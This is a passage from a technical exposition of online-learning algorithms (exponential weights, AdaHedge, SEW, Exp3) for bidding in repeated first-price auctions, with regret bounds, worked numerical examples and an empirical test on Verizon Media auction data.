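The table shows the regret on both inputs over 10,000 rounds.

| Learning rate | Regret when A always pays | Regret when A and B alternate | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 693 | 1.25 | 694 |
| 0.01 | 69.6 | 12.5 | 81.8 |
| 0.0235 | 29.7 | 29.4 | 58.9 |
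| 0.1 | 7.2 | 125 | 132 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1,155 | 1,251 |

The best rate for two actions is 0.0235, where each of the two costs makes up half of the bound. An opponent can push regret close to the bound by playing the inputs one after the other. With 9,000 alternating rounds followed by 1,000 in which A always pays, regret at this rate is about 56, against a bound of 59. The alternation has to come first because it adds the most regret when the totals are equal, which is when a single payoff shifts the probabilities furthest. It also leaves the totals equal, so the learner then has to learn about A from scratch.

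Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, prove that this is the worst an opponent can do to exponential weights with two actions. With more than two, they split the actions into two halves, reward the halves in turn, and finish with a run that rewards only one action. If the number of actions is even, regret then approaches √((T/2) ln N) as T grows, even if the learner uses the best fixed rate. If N is odd, regret comes within a factor of √(1 − 1/N²) of that limit, a difference of 0.005% for 101 bids. The theorem's constant is therefore exact for this rule. They also show that a learning rate that only decreases over time does not lower it.

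A first-price auction can produce both sequences with a smaller gap between payoffs. Let v = 1 and let the possible bids be 0 and 0.5. If the highest rival bid is always 0, a bid of 0 earns 0.5 more than a bid of 0.5 in every round. If the highest rival bid alternates between 0 and 0.5, the bid with the 0.5 advantage changes every round. Regret on the constant sequence is still about (ln 2)/η, because the learner takes longer to shift to the better bid but loses less per round until it does. Regret on the alternating sequence falls to about ηT/32, a quarter of the earlier figure, because it depends on the square of the payoff gap.

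### The price of a wrong learning rate

A bidder seldom knows the ideal rate exactly. Suppose it uses c times the ideal. The first term of the bound is then 1/c times as large as it should be and the second c times as large. Since the two were equal, the bound as a whole grows by the factor

(c + 1/c)/2.

A rate twice or half the ideal raises the bound by 25%, from 152 to 190 in the example with 101 bids. A tenfold error in either direction multiplies the ideal bound by 5.05, to about 767. The ideal rate is inversely proportional to the square root of T, so misjudging the horizon by a given factor raises the bound less than misjudging the rate by the same factor. Someone who plans for 10,000 rounds and plays 40,000 has a rate twice too high, which makes the bound 25% larger than it would be at the ideal rate for 40,000 rounds.

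Confusing units is worse. If the bidder sets its rate for payoffs in dollars and then enters them in cents, c is 100 and the bound grows fiftyfold, to about 7,600. Nobody can earn more than 10,000 in this game, so a bound that large guarantees little.

The factor is the same for c and 1/c, but the bidder's actual losses can differ. In the table, a rate that is too high does very well when one action is always best, and a rate that is too low does very well against noise. The factor measures how much protection the bidder gives up when it doesn't know which kind of sequence is coming.

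It also explains why published learning rates differ so much. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, derives √(2 ln N / T), half the rate given above, because the second term in its proof is ηT/2 instead of ηT/8. In the example, that proof guarantees a regret of about 304, while the sharper formula gives 190 for the same rate. Braverman and colleagues use √(ln N / T), about 0.35 times the ideal rate, for which the sharper formula gives 242. Two papers may quote different guarantees for nearly the same rule, mainly because one proves its bound more carefully.

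The guarantee at a fixed rate is also weak in the early rounds. After 100 rounds at a rate of 0.061, the regret bound is 76.7, which is most of what anyone could have earned. A bidder who needs a good guarantee at every point has to start with a higher rate and lower it over time.

### How much better another rule could do

Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) prove in *How to Use Expert Advice* that no rule can improve on √((T/2) ln N) by a constant factor for all N and T. They study a forecaster who predicts a sequence of yes-or-no events with the help of N experts, but the argument carries over to actions and payoffs.

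Let a fair coin decide, separately for each action and each round, whether the action pays 0 or 1. No learner can predict the coins, so every learner earns T/2 on average. Each fixed action also earns T/2 on average, but its total has a standard deviation of √T/2, and the benchmark is whichever action turns out luckiest. The largest of N independent draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean when N is large. The luckiest action therefore beats the learner by about

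(√T/2) · √(2 ln N) = √((T/2) ln N).

If regret averages this much over random sequences, some sequence must produce at least that much. This amount matches the guarantee for exponential weights.

The match is exact only in the limit, as both T and N grow. The luckiest of 101 actions is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, not the 3.04 that the formula gives. Over 10,000 rounds, no rule can therefore guarantee regret below roughly 125, while exponential weights guarantees 152. The gap is proportionally wider when there are two actions and exactly one earns a reward in each round. The best possible guarantee is then about √(T/2π), a result that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues credit to Thomas Cover. Over 10,000 rounds this is about 40, compared with 59 for exponential weights. They also describe a forecasting strategy that is optimal for every N and T, but their method of computing it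 takes time that grows exponentially with N.

An opponent in an auction has less freedom, but the random argument still works in a weaker form. In the earlier example with v = 1, a fair coin sets the highest rival bid to 0 or 0.5, so no bidding rule can earn more than 0.5 a round on average. Always bidding 0.5 earns exactly T/2, and always bidding 0 earns 1 in every round when the rival bid is 0. The better of the two beats T/2 by about 0.2√T on average, or 20 over 10,000 rounds. So regret in a first-price auction must grow at least as fast as √T, whatever rule the bidder follows. The argument doesn't give the factor √(ln N) because it uses only two bids.

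### A better bound when the best bid loses little

The bound √((T/2) ln N) allows for the worst sequence, but many sequences are easier. Let L* be the total loss of the best fixed bid, with losses equal to 1 minus the payoff. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the learner's total loss is at most

(ηL* + ln N)/(1 − exp(−η)).

The proof is the same as before except for one step. In place of Hoeffding's lemma it uses the fact that, for x between 0 and 1, the curve exp(−ηx) lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. The excess then depends on how much the learner loses and no longer on the number of rounds. With the rate η = ln(1 + √(2 ln N / L*)), the regret is at most

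√(2L* ln N) + ln N.

In a first-price auction with v = 1, a winning bid's loss is the price it pays, and a losing bid's loss is 1. The best bid's total loss, L*, is therefore small when it wins nearly every round at a low price. If rivals never bid more than a cent, always bidding 0.01 wins all 10,000 rounds and loses 100 in total. With 101 bids, the new bound is about 35 instead of 152, at a learning rate of 0.27 instead of 0.061. The bidder can learn faster because there is less noise to react to. The new bound is lower than the old one as long as L* is below about 2,350. If the best bid loses nothing, regret can stay below ln N, about 4.6, however long the game lasts.

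For auctions in which there is very little left to earn, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a counterpart bound of √(2G* ln N) + ln N, where G* is the total payoff of the best fixed bid. Suppose rivals always bid 0.99. The best fixed bid is then 0.99, which earns 0.01 a round, or 100 over 10,000 rounds. Regret is at most 35, which is still a large share of the 100 available. The older bound of 152 is useless here, because even a bidder who never won a round would have a regret of only 100.

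Both versions have a catch: the bidder has to know L* or G* in advance to set the rate.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Because the benchmark is a constant bid, low regret does not show how the bidder compares with a well-timed sequence of changing bids. In the 1,500-round auction at the end of the previous section, a bidder who switched from 0.2 to 0.4 after the first 1,000 rounds would have earned 800, about 204 more than exponential weights. To compete with such sequences, the learner needs a different rule, such as fixed share, which moves a little weight from each action to the others after every round so that no action falls too far behind to recover. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026), fixed share's regret against the best sequence with at most s switches is of order √(Ts · ln(NT)). The guarantee weakens as the number of switches grows,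 and it provides no useful bound when the benchmark switches in nearly every round.

The benchmark also holds the rivals' bids fixed, even if they would have changed had the bidder bid differently. Suppose v = 1, the bidder can bid 0 or 0.5, and its only rival repeats the bidder's bid from the previous round. If the bidder always bids 0.5, so does the rival. Against those bids, 0.5 is the best fixed bid, so the regret is zero. But if the bidder had always bid 0, the rival would have too, and the bidder would have earned 1 a round instead of 0.5. Exponential weights can settle on either bid in this auction, depending on the early draws, because the rival copies the bidder and matching the rival's bid is the best response. The regret bound holds in both cases, even though the bidder earns twice as much by bidding 0.

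Finally, a learner can have low regret and still earn nothing. If rivals bid more than the item is worth to the bidder in every round, no bid can make a profit. The best fixed bid therefore earns zero, and a learner that also earns zero has no regret.

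## Setting the learning rate when the horizon and the data are unknown

To use the best fixed learning rate, √(8 ln N / T), a bidder has to know the number of rounds T in advance. That rate is also tuned for the worst sequence of rival bids, even if the actual sequence turns out to be easy. The first problem has simple solutions, but the second is harder because the bidder has to find out how difficult the sequence is while bidding.

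### Restarting with longer horizons

The oldest way to handle an unknown horizon is the doubling trick. The bidder divides play into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds and treats each block as if it were the whole horizon. At the start of a block of n rounds, it resets every weight to 1, discarding what it has learned, and sets the learning rate to √(8 ln N / n).

The regret over the whole run is at most the sum of the blocks' regrets, because the best bid for the whole run cannot earn more within a block than that block's best bid. Each block's bound is √2 times the previous one, so the last few blocks make up most of the sum. Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, calculate that doubling the horizon in this way increases a bound proportional to √T by a factor of at most √2/(√2 − 1) ≈ 3.41. Multiplying the horizon by 2.62 instead of 2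 reduces this factor to 3.33, the lowest their formula allows. In the running example of 101 bids and 10,000 rounds, the block bounds add up to about 412, compared with 152 for a bidder who knew the horizon.

If the bidder restarts the rule after blocks of equal length, it has to learn again at regular intervals, and its regret typically grows in proportion to T. Doubling the horizon at each restart avoids this but weakens guarantees that are much better than √T. Besson and Kaufmann prove that if a rule has regret of order log T on random payoffs, restarting it in about log T blocks raises the regret to order (log T)². To keep the logarithmic rate, they use horizons that grow far faster, for example by squaring the previous one.

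The restarts also waste evidence. After 8,191 rounds, a bidder with 101 possible bids goes back to choosing each with a probability of about 1%, however clearly the earlier rounds favoured some bids over others.

### A rate that falls every round

The bidder can keep its totals and lower the rate gradually. In round t it computes

η_t = 2√(ln N / t)

and bids b with probability proportional to exp(η_t · U_{t−1}(b)). As in the mean-based version described earlier, the current rate multiplies the whole total.

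For any rate that never rises, the regret after T rounds is at most

(ln N)/η_T + (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)/8.

With the rate above, the first term is √(T ln N)/2. The second is no larger, because the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T. Their sum is therefore at most √(T ln N), which is √2 times the bound for a known horizon, or 215 instead of 152 in the running example. This guarantee holds after every round. After 100 rounds the bound is 21.5, compared with 76.7 for the fixed rate.

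With 101 bids, the rate falls from 4.3 in the first round to 0.43 in round 100 and 0.043 in round 10,000. It starts above the best fixed rate and drops below it halfway through the run.

### AdaHedge and the mix loss

A rate that depends only on the round number falls equally fast on easy and difficult sequences. AdaHedge instead lowers the rate only as far as the payoffs make necessary. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2014), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, define it using two measures of the learner's loss in a round. If ℓ_t(b) is 1 minus the payoff of bid b, the expected loss is h_t = Σ p_t(b) · ℓ_t(b), and the mix loss is

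m_t = −(1/η_t) · ln Σ p_t(b) · exp(−η_t · ℓ_t(b)).

The mix loss is an average that gives low losses more weight than the expected loss does, so it never exceeds the expected loss. The difference δ_t = h_t − m_t is the mixability gap. It is zero when all bids have the same loss, and close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one bid.

At a fixed rate, the mix losses over T rounds add up to at most L* + (ln N)/η, where L* is the total loss of the best fixed bid. If M is the sum of the mix losses and D is the sum of the gaps, then

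regret = (M − L*) + D.

The first part is the cost of learning slowly and the second is the cost of chasing noise. The proof in the previous section replaced D with its largest possible value, ηT/8. But a bidder with full feedback can compute D as it goes along. AdaHedge uses the measured value to keep the two costs in balance:

η_t = (ln N)/D_{t−1}, where D_{t−1} = δ₁ + … + δ_{t−1}.

Before the first round, D is zero and the rate is infinite, so the bidder follows the leader and splits ties evenly. The rate never rises, because D never decreases.

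For example, in the four-round auction from earlier, the item is worth 0.8, the possible bids are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the first three rival bids are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Round | Learning rate | Probabilities | Expected loss | Mix loss | Gap | Total gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | infinite | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 5.49 | 0.08, 0.69, 0.23 | 0.954 | 0.931 | 0.023 | 0.223 |
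| 3 | 4.93 | 0.07, 0.47, 0.47 | 0.680 | 0.641 | 0.039 | 0.262 |

In round 1 the three bids lose 1, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.8. At an infinite rate the mix loss is the increase in the smallest total loss, here 0.6, so the gap is 0.2 and the next rate is (ln 3)/0.2 ≈ 5.49. The payoff totals after round 1 are 0, 0.4 and 0.2. At the new rate these give weights of 1, 9 and 3, and hence the probabilities in the second row. Only the bid of 0.6 wins in round 2, so the expected loss is 1 − 0.2 × 3/13 ≈ 0.954. The gap is small, so the rate hardly changes. For round 4 the rate is (ln 3)/0.262 ≈ 4.19.

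The regret of AdaHedge is at most 2D. To turn this into a bound known in advance, let r_t again be the spread of payoffs in round t, and let L be the largest spread. De Rooij and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

√(ln N · Σ r_t²) + L · ((4/3) ln N + 2).

In the running example this is about 223, only slightly more than the 215 for the decreasing rate. In return, the bidder doesn't need to know the range of payoffs, because switching from dollars to cents multiplies D by 100, divides the rate by 100 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The bound also falls to about 116 if rivals outbid the whole list in 7,500 of the 10,000 rounds. A bidder with a decreasing rate can get a similar benefit by counting only the rounds in which payoffs differed between bids. In the earlier auction where the best bid lost only 100 in total, AdaHedge guarantees regret of at most 70 for a bidder who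 doesn't know that total, compared with 35 for one who does.

Setting the learning rate from a bound on D avoids having to measure D, but a loose bound leads to a poor rate (Orabona, *Online Learning*, 2026). Two rules with the same worst-case guarantee can perform very differently in practice.

### What the remedies gain and lose

The two simple inputs from the previous section, again over 10,000 rounds, show the difference.

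| Rule | Regret when A always pays | Regret when A and B alternate | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rate for 10,000 rounds | 29.7 | 29.4 | 59 |
| Doubling trick | 94 | 69 | 160 |
| Decreasing rate | 1.1 | 41 | 83 |
| AdaHedge | 0.8 | 41 | 86 |

When A always gives the reward, AdaHedge's probabilities concentrate on A within a few rounds. The gaps then vanish and the learning rate settles at about 1.09, roughly 46 times the fixed rate. When the rewarded action alternates, the gaps persist and AdaHedge lowers its rate almost exactly as the decreasing rule does. Doubling performs worst on both inputs.

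AdaHedge can also lower its rate too far. A few difficult early rounds increase D and lower the rate, which spreads the probabilities more evenly. Later gaps are then larger, and they lower the rate further. De Rooij and colleagues demonstrate this with two actions over 1,000 rounds. In one experiment, the better action's lead grows like t^0.4 and the final losses are 508 and 492. AdaHedge's regret is still rising at the end, and so is the regret with a fixed rate of 0.0745, the best fixed rate for the worst case. Follow the leader and a fixed rate of 1 both do very well. In another experiment, the lead grows like t^0.6, the final losses are 532 and 468, and AdaHedge's regret stops growing.

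Their remedy, FlipFlop, alternates between follow the leader and AdaHedge according to the gaps each has accumulated. With losses between 0 and 1, its regret is at most 5.64 times that of follow the leader, plus 3.73. FlipFlop also has a worst-case bound of the same form as AdaHedge's, with a leading constant of 5.64 instead of 2. A bidder who already has good reason to expect one kind of sequence can therefore get a much smaller bound by using whichever of the two algorithms suits it.

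### Payoffs drawn from a fixed distribution

The decreasing rate did nearly as well as AdaHedge when A always paid, although nothing in its formula responds to the payoffs. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, prove that this was no accident. Suppose that the payoffs in each round come independently from one fixed distribution, and that the best action's expected payoff exceeds every other action's by at least Δ. With three or more actions, the rate 2√(ln N / t) then keeps regret against that best action below

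(4 ln N + 25)/Δ

however long the game lasts. The bidder doesn't need to know Δ or even that the payoffs are random. No rule can do better by more than a constant factor, since for every rule some such distribution produces regret of at least (ln N)/(256Δ) once the game is long enough.

The proof divides the game into two phases. In the first, which lasts about 8(ln N)/Δ² rounds, noise can make another action look best. The worst-case bound limits regret in this phase to order (ln N)/Δ. After that, the best action's lead at round t is very likely at least Δt/2. The learning rate times this lead is at least Δ√(t ln N), which keeps growing even though the rate falls. The probabilities of the other actions therefore shrink so quickly that they add only a finite amount of regret over all later rounds.

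The fixed rate and the doubling trick have no such guarantee. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that the regret of both methods grows like √(T ln N) even when one action always has loss 0 and the others always have loss 1. The fixed rate is low from the start because it has to be safe for the whole horizon. With 101 bids, it takes about 76 rounds to move to the good bid if T is 10,000 and about 760 if T is a million. The doubling trick starts each block with a rate suited to that block, but each restart makes the bidder learn again which bid is good. A bidder who knows the horizon may therefore prefer the decreasing rate, even though its worst-case regret bound is 41% larger.

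In simulations with ten actions, Mourtada and Gaïffas gave one action an expected loss of 0.3, two actions 0.4 and the other seven 0.5. Over 50 runs, the average regret of the decreasing rate was small and constant, close to that of AdaHedge and follow the leader. The fixed rate and the doubling trick did clearly worse. When the best action had a very small expected loss (0.04, with a gap of 0.04), AdaHedge did better than the decreasing rate.

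In first-price auctions the formula gives a weak bound when the list of bids is fine, because Δ is then small. A bid one cent above the best bid wins at least as often and earns one cent less when it wins, so its expected payoff is at most one cent lower. If the list is in whole cents and payoffs are in dollars, Δ is therefore at most 0.01, provided the next cent above the best bid is on the list. With 101 bids the bound is then at least 4,346, which improves on √(T ln N) only after about 4.1 million rounds.

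Yet comparisons between neighbouring bids have little noise. Whenever both bids win, the lower one earns exactly one cent more, so a bidder could safely learn faster. The decreasing learning rate does not adjust to this. Mourtada and Gaïffas construct a noiseless case in which one action beats the rest by the same tiny amount in every round, and the regret with this rate is still of order √(T ln N).

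### Running several rates at once

Squint (Koolen and van Erven, 2015) averages over a range of learning rates instead of using one. For each bid b it tracks R(b), the learner's regret so far against that bid, and V(b), the sum of the squared per-round payoff differences. It gives b a probability proportional to its starting weight times the average of η · exp(ηR(b) − η²V(b)) over the range of rates η. High rates have more influence when V(b) is small, as it is for neighbouring bids. The regret against b is then of order √(V(b) · ln N) + ln N, and in the noiseless case above it stays of order ln N. *The many faces of online learning* (van der Hoeven, 2021) explains that Squint is itself a form of exponential weights, with a different loss function and with the learning rate treated as an unknown to be learned along with the best action. MetaGrad (van Erven and Koolen, 2016) applies the idea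 to choices from a continuous range. It runs one copy of a learner for each rate on a grid, and a master rule combines their answers. Each rate on the grid is half the one before, so 16 copies are enough for a billion rounds.

### Evidence from real data

Real sequences are often easier than the worst case. In *From Many Models, One*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026) combined forecasts of quarterly US economic growth from many randomly generated neural networks. Follow the leader and AdaHedge did particularly well, beating simple averages and other conventional combinations. The best ensembles cut the mean squared error by up to 54% compared with always forecasting the historical average. That figure reflects both the networks and the combination rule, so it doesn't show how much the choice of rate contributed. Ballarin and colleagues also extend the Δ-dependent bounds for follow the leader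 and the decreasing rate to losses that are correlated over time, which are closer to what a bidder faces than independent draws. Unlike economic growth, however, rival bidders may react to what the learner does.

### Recognising a bad rate in a log of bids

If the log includes the highest rival bid in each round, the bidder can work out every bid's total payoff and check whether its behaviour fits those totals.

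A learning rate that is too low can leave bidding nearly uniform late in the run. Suppose one bid has earned 0.05 a round more than another for 5,000 rounds, a lead of 250. At a rate of 0.061 the better bid should be millions of times as likely, but at 0.001 it is only 1.28 times as likely. Confusing cents with dollars can cause this. Bidding can also be nearly uniform at a suitable rate if the totals are close, perhaps because rivals outbid the whole list in most rounds, or if the doubling trick has just restarted.

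If the rate is too high, the bidder changes its bid after every lost auction. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a single round can change the odds between two bids by at most a factor of exp(η), which is a 6% change at a rate of 0.061 and a factor of 148 at a rate of 5. Random draws produce many changes of bid at any rate, so counting changes is not enough to detect the problem. A better test takes late rounds in which the bidder made the same bid and compares its next bids after winning with those after losing. At a suitable rate, the two sets should look almost alike. The test uses late rounds because a decreasing rate is meant to be high at first.

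The bidder can make a more exact check with the mix loss, by computing M − L* and D from the log and seeing which is larger. When A always pays and the rate is 0.001, M − L* is 693 and D is 0.25, so almost all of the regret came from learning too slowly. When A and B alternate and the rate is 0.1, M − L* is zero and D is about 125, so all of the regret came from reacting to noise. The bidder can then replay the log at other rates and compare the expected payoffs. Like regret, the replay is less informative if the rivals were reacting to the bidder.

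## Fitting the rule to auctions: many bids, changing values and partial feedback

The guarantees so far assume a short list of bids, an item whose value never changes, and full feedback. In practice, bidders can often name any price, advertisers value each page view differently, and bidders in many auctions learn little more than who won. Exponential weights can handle all of these conditions, but usually with more regret.

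### Choosing a grid of bids

A bidder who may bid any amount between 0 and 1 has to pick a finite grid of bids before keeping a weight for each one. Choosing the grid is difficult in a first-price auction because the payoff jumps from 0 to v − m when the bid reaches the highest rival bid m, where v is the bidder's value, and then falls by one cent for every extra cent bid. If v = 1 and m is always 0.405, the best bid earns 0.595 a round. On a grid of whole cents, the best bid is 0.41, which earns 0.59, while 0.40 earns nothing.

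So the grid needs a point just above the best bid, and a point just below it is no use. Han and colleagues express this as an inequality. If b is at most v, and b′ is a higher bid, then

u(b, m) ≤ u(b′, m) + (b′ − b).

If a bid b wins, any higher bid b′ also wins. When both would win, b′ costs b′ − b more. When only b′ would win, the bidder loses money only if b′ exceeds their value v, and then loses at most b′ − b. Rounding bids up to a grid with step ε therefore costs the bidder at most ε per round.

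A finer grid reduces this cost but adds bids. With full feedback, regret against the best bid of any size is at most about

εT + √((T/2) ln(1/ε)).

Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is 100 + 152 = 252 with a step of one cent, 10 + 186 = 196 with a tenth of a cent, and 1 + 215 = 216 with a hundredth of a cent. It is lowest, at about 195, with a step of 0.14 cents. A grid that is much too fine raises the bound only slightly, but it gives the bidder more weights to update.

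The jumps also mean that the average payoff can have more than one peak, as Achddou, Cappé and Garivier (2021) point out in *Fast Rate Learning in Stochastic First Price Bidding*. In the earlier example where v = 1 and a fair coin sets m to 0 or 0.5, bids of 0 and 0.5 are equally good, and a bid of 0.25 is worse. A bidder who improved its bid in small steps could get stuck on the lower of two peaks. Exponential weights avoids this problem because it scores every grid point separately.

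### One copy of the rule for each value

When the item's value changes from round to round, the benchmark becomes a policy instead of a constant bid. A policy is a function f that gives a bid f(v) for each value v.

When there are only a few possible values, the bidder can run a separate copy of exponential weights for each. The copy for the current value chooses the bid, and only that copy updates its weights. If there are k values and value i comes up T_i times, the regrets add up to at most the sum of √((T_i/2) ln N). That sum is largest when all values are equally common, which gives √(k(T/2) ln N). With ten values, 101 bids and 10,000 rounds, the bound rises from 152 to 480. (Separate copies also give a seller who knows the rule a way to exploit the bidder.)

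This fails when values are continuous, because the same value may never come up twice. The bidder can group similar values into M bins and run one copy per bin. Han and colleagues show that, at a fixed learning rate, this is the same as running exponential weights over every policy that assigns one grid bid to each bin. A policy's total payoff is the sum of what its bids earned in the separate bins, so its weight is a product with one factor per bin. The probability of bidding b in the current bin is proportional to the total weight of all policies that bid b there. The factors from the other bins add up to the same amount for every b, so they cancel. With 22 bins and 22 bids there are about 3 × 10²⁹ policies, but the bidder stores only 484 totals.

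Han and colleagues compare the learner with the best Lipschitz policy, meaning one whose bids for two items never differ by more than the items' values do. They need a restriction like this because, if all the values are different, an arbitrary policy f could bid m_t in every round, like the clairvoyant bidder described earlier.

With M bins and a grid of M bids, every Lipschitz policy lies at most 2/M below some policy on the grid, so rounding up adds at most 2T/M to the regret. There are M^M grid policies, so the full-feedback bound, with ln(M^M) = M ln M, adds √((T/2) M ln M). Over a million rounds with M = 100, the two terms are about 20,000 and 15,200. With M near T^(1/3), both terms grow roughly like T^(2/3), much faster than √T. Using separate bins wastes information because each bin's copy of the learning rule starts from scratch, even though a Lipschitz policy bids almost the same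 in neighbouring bins.

### Chained and Successive Exponential Weighting

Han and colleagues reduce regret against Lipschitz policies to order √T · log T, for any sequence of values and rival bids. Their method relies on comparing bids that are close together. Bids in an interval of width Δ can have very different payoffs, since some may win where others lose. But if none of them is above v, then by the rounding-up inequality the highest bid earns at most Δ less than any other bid in the interval.

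An action with this property is "Δ-good". If the list contains one, exponential weights can achieve regret of order √(TΔ ln N) instead of √(T ln N), even if the learner doesn't know which action it is. The improvement comes from lower variance. Let X be some other action's payoff minus the good action's payoff in the same round. X can be as low as −1 but never exceeds Δ. If its average is zero or more, X can't often be far below zero, and its variance is at most 2Δ. The learner can therefore detect a better action sooner and use a higher learning rate. Han and colleagues set the rate in round t to the smaller of √(ln N/(tΔ)) and 1/4.

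Chained Exponential Weighting (ChEW) applies this at several scales. At level ℓ it lists enough policies to come within 2^(−ℓ) of every Lipschitz policy, and it attaches each of them to the closest policy one level up, forming a tree. For each policy above the bottom level, ChEW runs exponential weights over the policies attached to it, plus an extra policy that always makes the highest bid of any bottom-level policy beneath it. The extra policy is Δ-good, with Δ proportional to 2^(−ℓ), and the logarithm of the number of policies, ln N, is proportional to 2^ℓ. The product of Δ and ln N therefore stays about the same across levels, and each level adds regret of order √T. There are about log₂√T levels, or nine for a million rounds.

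Nobody could run ChEW for long, because the number of policies at the bottom level grows exponentially with √T. Successive Exponential Weighting (SEW) gets the same order of regret by combining the levels with bins. Each node in its tree stands for a bin of values and an interval of bids. At the next level the bin splits in two, and for each half the node has four options:

- the lower half of its interval of bids
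- the middle half
- the upper half
- a fixed bid at the top of the interval, which serves as the good action

Within half a bin, a Lipschitz policy's bids vary by at most a quarter of the interval's width. The three halves overlap so that one of them always contains all of these bids.

To bid, the bidder starts at the top level and finds the bin that contains the current value. It draws one of the four options by exponential weights, moves into the chosen interval and draws again. It stops when it draws a fixed bid or reaches the last level, where it bids the middle of the interval. Once it sees m, it calculates the payoffs at the last level and then moves upwards, assigning each node the average payoff of its options.

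All this takes time of order √T per round, so T^(3/2) in total, and memory proportional to T. Over a million rounds, the bidder updates about 3,000 totals after each auction. Han and colleagues argue that this running time is hard to improve, since a grid fine enough for √T regret has about √T bids and the bidder has to evaluate each one every round.

However, the constants in the proof are so large that SEW's regret bound exceeds the total payoff at stake until about the billionth round. The theorem describes how regret grows, but any case for using SEW in practice has to be based on data.

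### The test on Verizon Media's auctions

Han and colleagues tested SEW on first-price auction records that Verizon Media's bidding platform collected from three websites between 24 March and 22 April 2020. The datasets, A, B and C, contain about 0.54, 1.00 and 1.57 million auctions. Each record gives the lowest bid that would have won and Verizon Media's estimate of the value. The data include only auctions in which the value was higher than this lowest winning bid.

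SEW had three competitors, each of which used a recent window of data, usually one day:

- linear shading, which bids a fixed fraction of the value
- non-linear shading, which bids a curved function of the value with two parameters
- distribution learning, which finds the best reply to the recent rival bids as if the next one came from the same distribution

SEW earned the most on all three datasets. In dataset A, most of the highest rival bids sat at a few prices. SEW found those prices and earned around 30% more than the competing methods. The shading rules missed those prices because they tie the bid closely to the value. Where rival bids were spread more evenly, SEW beat non-linear shading by around 5%. Distribution learning did better than shading on dataset A but poorly on B and C. One likely reason is that it ignores any link between the value and the rival bids, which had a correlation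 of 0.66 in dataset A.

This is encouraging, but the test replayed recorded bids, so rivals could not react to SEW. Han and colleagues also used a learning rate about four times the one in their theory, and they gave the four rules none of the side information a real bidder might have, such as details about the user.

### Policies that are too flexible

The Lipschitz condition rules out some sensible policies, such as staying out of the auction when the value is below a threshold and bidding well above zero when it is higher. An alternative is to compare the learner with every monotone policy, meaning one that never bids less for a more valuable item.

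Han and colleagues prove that no learner can keep up with that benchmark. In their construction, the first value is 1/2 and a fair coin sets m to 0 or 1/8 in each round. The next value is slightly higher if m was 0 and slightly lower if m was 1/8. Each step is half the size of the one before, so after an upward step all later values stay above the current one, and after a downward step they stay below it. Every value above the final one was therefore followed by a downward step, which means m was 1/8 in that round, and m was 0 in every round with a value below the final one. A monotone policy that bids 0 below the final value and 1/8 above it matches m in every round before the last, and its bid at the final value can be chosen to match m there too.

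Because the learner can't predict the coin, its best option is to bid 1/8 every time. This overpays by 1/16 on average, so its expected regret is at least T/16. The monotone policy does better by using differences in value that soon become far smaller than a cent. If the values are random, with a distribution that isn't too concentrated, the learner can again achieve regret of order √T · log T against monotone policies.

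All of these results assume that a bidder's actions don't affect its value. But an advertiser's value can depend on its past wins, because a user who has just seen an ad gains little from seeing it again. Heymann and Sakhi (2026), in *Learning to Bid in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Dynamic Values*, note that bidding the current value is then not optimal, even in a second-price auction. They use a planning method instead of exponential weights.

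### Estimating the payoffs of bids not made

With bandit feedback, the bidder can't directly update the weights of the bids it didn't make. The standard solution is importance weighting, which scales up each observation to make up for the rounds in which the bidder would have missed it. Let ℓ(b) = 1 − u(b) be the loss from bid b, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The bidder estimates it as

ℓ̂(b) = ℓ(b)/p(b) if it made bid b, and 0 if it didn't.

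Since it makes bid b with probability p(b), this estimate averages p(b) · ℓ(b)/p(b) = ℓ(b), the correct value, for every bid b on the list.

Exponential weights with these estimates is called Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Working with losses helps here because a bid's weight then falls only when the bidder makes that bid, so the bids it doesn't make gain probability relative to those it keeps making.

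The estimates are noisy, and the noise adds regret. Feng, Podimata and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Learning to Bid Without Knowing your Value*, use a version of the regret bound that allows for this:

R(T) ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) · Σ_t Σ_b p_t(b) · E[ℓ̂_t(b)²].

For Exp3, the average of ℓ̂(b)² is at most p(b) · (1/p(b))² = 1/p(b). Multiplying by p(b) gives 1, and summing over the bids gives N. The bound becomes (ln N)/η + ηTN/2, and the best learning rate, √(2 ln N/(TN)), makes it

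R(T) ≤ √(2TN ln N).

With 101 bids and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 3,050, compared with 152 under full feedback. To guarantee regret of at most 0.01 a round, the bidder needs about 9.3 million rounds instead of 23,000.

The bound now depends on N itself and not just on its logarithm, so a fine grid makes it much larger. The bidder has to balance a rounding loss of εT against √(2TN ln N), with N about 1/ε. Over 10,000 rounds, the best grid has about 16 bids, compared with about 700 under full feedback, and it guarantees regret of at most about 1,570. As T grows, the best grid gives a regret bound of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

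### Small probabilities and implicit exploration

Dividing by p(b) makes the estimates volatile when p(b) is small. Suppose a bidder makes a bid that has probability 0.0001 and loses. The estimated loss is 10,000, as much as the bid could have lost in the whole game. At Exp3's learning rate of 0.003, this one auction multiplies the bid's weight by exp(−30), so the bidder is unlikely to try it again for a very long time. Over many repetitions of the game, these overestimates balance out because the estimate is almost always zero, which is usually too low. But a bidder plays the game only once, and the bound on expected regret does not limit how bad a single run can be.

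Exp3-IX, where IX stands for "implicit exploration", adds a small number γ to the denominator:

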